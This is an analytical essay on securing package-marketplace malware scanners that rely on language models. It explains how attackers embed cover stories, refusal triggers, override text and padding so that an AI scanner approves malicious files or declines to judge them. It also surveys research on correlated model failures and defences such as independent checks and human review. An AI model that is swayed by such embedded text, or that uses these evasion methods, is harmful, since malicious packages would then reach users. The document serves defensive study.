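Suppose a malicious program claims to be part of a well-known security product. Under the existing set-up, the model has to judge whether the claim is true. A signature check would show that the program has no valid signature from that company. This would make the claim much less convincing, and the attacker couldn't fix the problem by rewording it.

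Choi and colleagues did not test these checks because their extraction software doesn't produce the verified fields. Their experiment gives good reason to expect some benefit, but it can't show how much. A model might accept a detailed story even when the input shows that its source is unverified.

Some of the proposed checks are weaker than others, since an attacker can easily imitate a file name or version number but can't forge a signature without the publisher's private key. In the ALIBI attack, the researchers had already adjusted the timestamp, version and size to fit the claimed product.

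Many honest programs have no signature, particularly those from small developers and open-source projects. A marketplace that treated "unverified" as "malicious" would reject them all. If it gave the label little weight, an attacker could pose as an unknown developer and name no company for the software to check.

A valid signature or publisher account also shows only where a file came from. The Hades attackers used stolen access tokens to publish malicious versions of real packages, so checking the publisher's account would have confirmed that the right account had uploaded them. The scanner has to examine the code to determine whether the spreadsheet skill needs to print environment variables as a diagnostic step, because no signature can establish that.

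The same approach could help with code review. False claims of an earlier approval were among the most effective in Melo and colleagues' tests, because the reviewer couldn't check them against the code. A program with access to the project's records could look up whether the approval existed and give the reviewer the answer.

### Changing when a model refuses

Provenance checks and warnings do little to stop a refusal trigger. In JFrog's test, Claude began to describe the malware correctly, but a guardrail then replaced its answer. A prompt telling Claude to distrust the file might not have affected the guardrail.

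A provider could relax its safeguards for security firms whose identity and work it has checked. This would give the model the proof of authorisation that Campbell and colleagues want, because the provider would record the authorisation outside the conversation and an attacker couldn't obtain it by claiming it in a prompt.

How much an exemption helps would depend on which safeguards the provider relaxes. Looser cyber safeguards could prevent many refusals of the kind that Campbell and colleagues found when defenders asked for malware analysis. But the comments in the Hades packages and GuardBreaker were about biological and nuclear weapons, so they would presumably still trigger a guardrail against weapons requests if a firm's exemption covered only cyber requests.

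A cyber exemption could still make such attacks easier to notice. In the earlier example, a marketplace had 105 refusals a week, 100 from harmless files and five from attacks. If looser cyber safeguards reduced the harmless refusals to ten, a third of the remaining refusals would come from attacks, and staff would have good reason to look at each one.

Providers have strong reasons to keep their weapons safeguards even for trusted customers, because a malware analyst doesn't need instructions for building a weapon and an attacker might steal the analyst's account. But a scanner only needs to recognise a request for such instructions as part of a suspicious file. A provider could allow this by letting the scanner's input through the guardrail and restricting its output to a verdict and a few fixed fields, which would leave little room for dangerous instructions. Even with this change to the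 guardrail, the model itself might still refuse because of its training.

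## How should a pipeline treat verdicts and non-answers?

A pipeline should publish a file only if the model returned a valid benign verdict on the whole file and a check that doesn't depend on the model found nothing malicious. It should hold or block everything else. This takes staff time and delays harmless files. The second check also helps much less if it tends to miss the same malware as the model.

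Official advice supports this. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely. The article recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what a system can do, whatever the model answers. It also repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges than the outsider. Under this rule, a model that has read a publisher's package couldn't approve it alone, because publishers can't approve their own packages.

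The NCSC article doesn't discuss malware scanners, but ESET comes to the same conclusion about them. No LLM should have sole authority to call code safe, and a missing answer should trigger further checks.

### From the model's reply to a decision

The program first checks whether the model's provider reported a refusal, an error or a timeout. It then checks that the reply fits the schema and contains one of the permitted verdicts. If the provider reported any of these problems, or the reply fails the second check, the program records a non-answer and its cause.

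Non-answers need their own label in the records, because software that can store only "threat found" or "nothing found" will probably record them as "nothing found". *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes such a mistake in an experiment on finding errors planted in code and documents. Fourteen of 540 reviews had timed out, crashed or produced unreadable output, but were recorded as finding no errors. Eight of the 14 came from one set-up with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where nearly 9% of reviews failed. Song discovered the mistake in an audit and excluded the failed reviews, which in a marketplace would have looked like clean scans.

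The program can retry a failed scan once in a new conversation. It shouldn't keep retrying until it gets a verdict, because the attacker needs only one benign answer. If the model refuses to assess a file and then calls it benign on the retry, the program should treat the two results as a disagreement and hold the file.

Next, the program confirms that the model received the whole file. It can't leave this check to the model, which may not detect that anything is missing. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested two scanning methods with three models on 512 large JavaScript files. The scanners analysed only 69.1% to 85.7% of the files. One package from the Miasma wave stored its malicious code as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers in a 4.5 MB file.

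The researchers, affiliated with the scanning company Socket, built a tool that shrinks such files before the scan. It decodes hidden code, separates bundled libraries and removes code that doesn't seem to affect any sensitive operation. With this tool, the scanners analysed at least 98.8% of the files, and the share of malicious files they missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. Shrinking a file typically took 30 seconds, but the total cost of analysis fell by about a third. However, a "complete" scan covers only the code the tool kept, so the pipeline won't detect malicious code that the tool removed.

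Finally, the program compares the model's verdict with the results of the independent checks.

| Model's result | Independent checks | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, timeout or malformed reply | Any result | Record a non-answer, retry once, then hold |
| Benign verdict on part of the file | Any result | Record a non-answer, shrink or split the file and rescan, then hold if still incomplete |
| Benign verdict on the whole file | No alarm | Publish |
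| Benign verdict on the whole file | Alarm | Hold for a person |
| Suspicious | Any result | Hold for a person |
| Malicious | No alarm | Hold for a person |
| Malicious | Alarm | Block, and let the publisher appeal |

Holding suspicious files is stricter than ClawHub's February rule, but it stops a cover story that only gets a malicious file a milder label.

### Checks that embedded text can't persuade

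Several kinds of check don't interpret a file's explanations, so they won't approve a malicious file because of a cover story or refuse to analyze it because it mentions weapons.

| Check | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Malware signatures | Patterns from known malware | New malware, or known malware with small changes |
| Install hooks | Commands that run automatically during installation | Malware that runs only when a program loads the package |
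| Structural analysis | How data and commands move through the code | Code that the program assembles as it runs |
| Sandbox execution | What the program does in an isolated test environment | Malware that waits, or that detects the test and behaves normally |

(Malware signatures are different from the digital signatures that identify a publisher.)

Cohen lists three warning signs in JFrog's file that were detectable without a model. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, yet it ran a command during installation. It also decoded and ran a large disguised string, and it required Bun, a program for running JavaScript, for no apparent reason.

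*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. Attackers used install hooks in 72% of the malicious packages. In 21%, all the malicious code was in the hooks, so a tool that read only the JavaScript files would have found nothing. But ordinary build tools use the same hooks, so a hook alone is weak evidence of malice.

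The table shows results for five of the tools. SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard also gave it descriptions of similar known malware.

| Tool | Method | Malicious packages caught | Alarms that were correct | Seconds per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Pattern rules and data-flow analysis | 89.9% | 97.0% | 2.6 |
| GENIE | Data-flow analysis | 46.1% | 99.8% | Not reported |
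| Packj (trace mode) | Sandbox and metadata | 95.5% | 56.8% | 17.9 |
| SocketAI | Language model | 44.4% | 98.2% | 146.3 |
| IntelGuard | Language model with known examples | 93.8% | 98.2% | Not reported |

SocketAI's result comes from the researchers' own reconstruction of a published method, so it may not reflect Socket's commercial scanner. GuardDog's figure may be too high because the experts who labelled the packages looked mainly at code flagged by GuardDog or another tool, OSSGadget.

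OSSGadget, a simple tool that doesn't interpret prose, raised many false alarms because it found the names of download commands in comments and documentation. A comment couldn't make it approve a file, but could make it flag a harmless one.

Nearly half of the packages in this test were malicious, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. GuardDog wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the harmless packages. In the invented marketplace, which receives 9,980 harmless and 20 malicious packages a day, that would mean about 245 false alarms and 18 correct ones, so about 7% of alarms would be correct. Packj would raise about 6,400 false alarms a day. The real false-alarm rates might be lower, since Guo and colleagues chose popular packages, which tend to cause more false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) cites a ten-day trial of another detector on PyPI and npm in which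 4.4% of alarms were correct.

### How much a second check helps

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of malicious files. If their misses are independent, 1% of malicious files (10% of 10%) will get past both. But some malware is hard for both to detect, so their misses may coincide more often. The correlation r between their misses is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same files.

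If each check misses a share p of malicious files, the share that both miss is p² plus a term for the correlation:

both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09r

| Correlation r | Malicious files that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.27 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A second check catches nine out of ten of the files the first one misses if the two checks' misses are independent, but fewer than half if those misses are correlated at r = 0.5.

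Guo and colleagues' figures are enough to calculate r, which they don't report. GuardDog missed 10.1% of the malicious packages and IntelGuard missed 6.2%. Both tools missed the same 2.6% of packages, compared with an expected 0.6% if their misses were independent, so r is about 0.27. For GuardDog and SocketAI, r is about −0.05, so their misses are almost independent. A rule-based tool can therefore catch much of the ordinary malware that a language model misses. The test didn't measure correlation on files with text aimed at AI scanners.

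The second check helps in this way only if an alarm from either check is enough to hold a file. Guo and colleagues suggest saving money by having GuardDog screen every package and a language model examine only those GuardDog flags. If the model can dismiss GuardDog's alarms, a malicious package gets through when either tool misses it. GuardDog and IntelGuard would then catch 86.3% of the malicious packages, compared with 97.4% if either alarm were enough. An attacker could also persuade the model to approve a flagged package.

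A second check can also raise too many false alarms to be useful. Adding Packj's static mode to GuardDog caught 665 more malicious packages but flagged 6,015 more harmless ones.

The formula gives an average over many files, but attackers don't submit files at random. An attacker who can privately test malware against both checks will submit only files that pass both, however low r is.

### Can the second check be another language model?

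Two models that read the same file are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Both receive the same cover story or refusal trigger, and both may lack the same evidence. Their developers also train them on overlapping data and teach them to refuse similar requests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) confirms this for ordinary multiple-choice questions across 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

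Different models also share weaknesses to prompt injection. In *CounterSteer* (2026), 62 replayed attacks worked on two unrelated models, compared with about eight expected if successes were independent. Refusals overlap too. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), nine models from six families failed to answer the same questions more often than chance would explain.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition to attack 13 models and replayed a selection of the successful attacks on all of them. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, where it was the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Adding a weak model to a strong one may give little extra protection,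 because an attack that works on the strong model often works on the weak one too. These attacks made agents take harmful actions, so the figures may differ for verdicts.

A second model can still be useful. In Song's experiment, the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the planted errors when it reviewed the material twice. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%. But two reviews by the best outside model did about as well, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than two different ones.

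Larger committees can also resist attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) recommends committees of models with different designs. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, committees of seven such models reduced the success rate of prompt injections to as little as 10–19%, while attackers evaded individual defences 32–67% of the time. Committees from a single model family helped much less in preliminary experiments reported in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026).

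A majority vote can discard correct answers from individual models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A scanner that uses several models can instead hold a file whenever any of them flags it, though this will also produce more false alarms.

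A committee also needs a rule for non-answers. If five of seven models refuse and the other two return "benign", a program that counts only valid votes will report a unanimous benign verdict. The program should require a minimum number of verdicts and record a non-answer if it gets fewer.

The overlap in wrong answers also varies greatly between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.465 for one pair and 0.021 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Operators should therefore measure the overlap for the models they plan to use, including on files with embedded text.

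### The invented marketplace with a second check

In the earlier example, the scanner refused to judge about 200 harmless packages and five malicious ones each day, so the marketplace held them. Suppose the marketplace runs a second check on these 205 packages. The check clears 90% of the harmless ones and one of the five malicious ones.

People then have to review 24 packages, 20 harmless and four malicious. At five minutes each, this takes two hours instead of 17. But the marketplace now publishes an average of 2.5 malicious packages a day, the 1.5 that the scanner already missed plus the one that the second check cleared.

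If the second check clears 90% of the 2,000 junk uploads, reviewers get 200 extra files and the marketplace publishes 1,800 useless but harmless packages. An attacker can prevent this by adding something to each upload that the second check will flag, such as a suspicious install hook, so that all 2,000 reach the reviewers.

A cap on held files per account would limit how much an attacker could flood the queue. With a cap of 20, an attacker with one account could add only 20 files.

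| Situation | Malicious packages published | Files for people to review | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review every refused file | 1.5 | 205 | 17 hours |
| The second check runs first | 2.5 | 24 | 2 hours |
| The same, plus junk that the second check mostly clears | 2.5 | 224 | 19 hours |
| The same, plus junk that the second check flags | 2.5 | 2,024 | 169 hours |
| The same, with at most 20 held files per account | 2.5 | 44 | Under 4 hours |

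The attacker could get around the limit by opening 100 accounts, so the marketplace also has to make accounts hard to create in bulk. New accounts could start with a lower limit. The limit should apply only to files awaiting review, so it doesn't slow a publisher who releases many packages without problems. An honest maker of security tools might still reach it if the scanner often refuses such tools, and would need a way to request a higher limit.

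### Treating embedded text as a warning sign

Cohen suggests treating text written to manipulate a scanner as evidence that the file is malicious, as Koi's scanner did. But harmless files can contain similar text, especially AI security tools and their documentation. For example, Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks for other researchers to use.

Embedded instructions to models are also common on ordinary websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 12,075 of them on 9,676 web pages. Site operators had placed many of these themselves, and others were in job advertisements and marketplace listings. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues assume that harmless packages can also contain prompt-like text, and they warn against treating such text alone as evidence of malice.

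Suppose such text appears in five of the marketplace's 20 malicious packages and in 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 50. A detector that found them all would flag about 55 packages, 9% of them malicious. That is about 45 times the rate among all packages, so the text is a strong reason to inspect a package more closely. But if the marketplace blocked every flagged package, it would reject ten harmless packages for each malicious one.

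The location of the text and the package's purpose can help reviewers decide. A prompt injection is easy to explain in the test folder of an AI security tool, but not at the top of the spreadsheet skill's script. If the package also has an unexplained install hook, the marketplace has good reason to block it. If the marketplace automatically blocked packages for the text alone, an attacker could also get an honest project blocked by planting the text in it.

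### Monitoring and regular tests

Frichette recommends an alert for sudden increases in refusals. The alert would reveal the flood of junk, but not a few targeted attacks. If the marketplace normally gets about 200 refusals a day, chance alone will often change the number by 14 or more, so five extra refusals won't stand out. To spot them, the operator has to break the numbers down by account, type of package and reason for refusal.

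David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed attempts can reveal an attack early. In a marketplace, one account might upload a series of nearly identical packages that the scanner first labels malicious, then refuses to assess, and finally labels benign. Without records of the earlier uploads, the last one would look like any other approved package.

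Operators should also regularly submit known malicious files to a copy of the whole pipeline. Some files should contain override text, a cover story, a refusal trigger or padding, and others should contain no embedded text. Operators should record whether the pipeline would have published each file, because the program may mishandle a correct verdict. To measure false alarms, they should also submit genuine security products.

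A small test can give false confidence. To be reasonably sure that the pipeline misses fewer than 1% of similar malicious files, the operator needs to test about 300 of them without a miss.

The operator should repeat the tests after every change to the model, prompt or surrounding software. The operator also needs to run them on a schedule, because providers can adjust their guardrails at any time. The test files need updating too. One machine-learning tool in the study by Guo and colleagues caught 87% of malware from 2021 but only 39% of malware from 2023, although the tool hadn't changed.

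### The cost in staff and delay

The automated checks take fairly little computer time. At the speeds Guo and colleagues measured, checking 10,000 packages would take about seven hours on one computer with GuardDog, about 50 with Packj's sandbox, and about 400 with SocketAI.

Staff time costs more. In the invented marketplace, having people review every refused file instead of using the second check would stop one more malicious package a day but add about 15 hours of work daily. The marketplace could also run a tool like GuardDog on the packages its scanner approves. If the two tools had a correlation of 0.27, this would stop about one more malicious package a day, but staff would spend 20 hours a day reviewing about 240 false alarms. Doing both would reduce the expected number of published malicious packages to about 0.5 a day and require five reviewers.

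Holding a package also delays harmless updates, some of which fix security flaws. The marketplace can't simply let publishers mark a release as urgent, because attackers would do the same. It could give priority to packages with many users, where a delayed fix would leave the most people exposed. But attackers also have more reason to hijack these packages, so reviewers would need to check their updates especially carefully, despite being under the most pressure to approve them.

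David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection, it may not be a good use for an LLM. A marketplace with nobody to review held files may be such a system. It could still use a model to raise alarms, as long as the model's benign verdict is never enough to publish a package.
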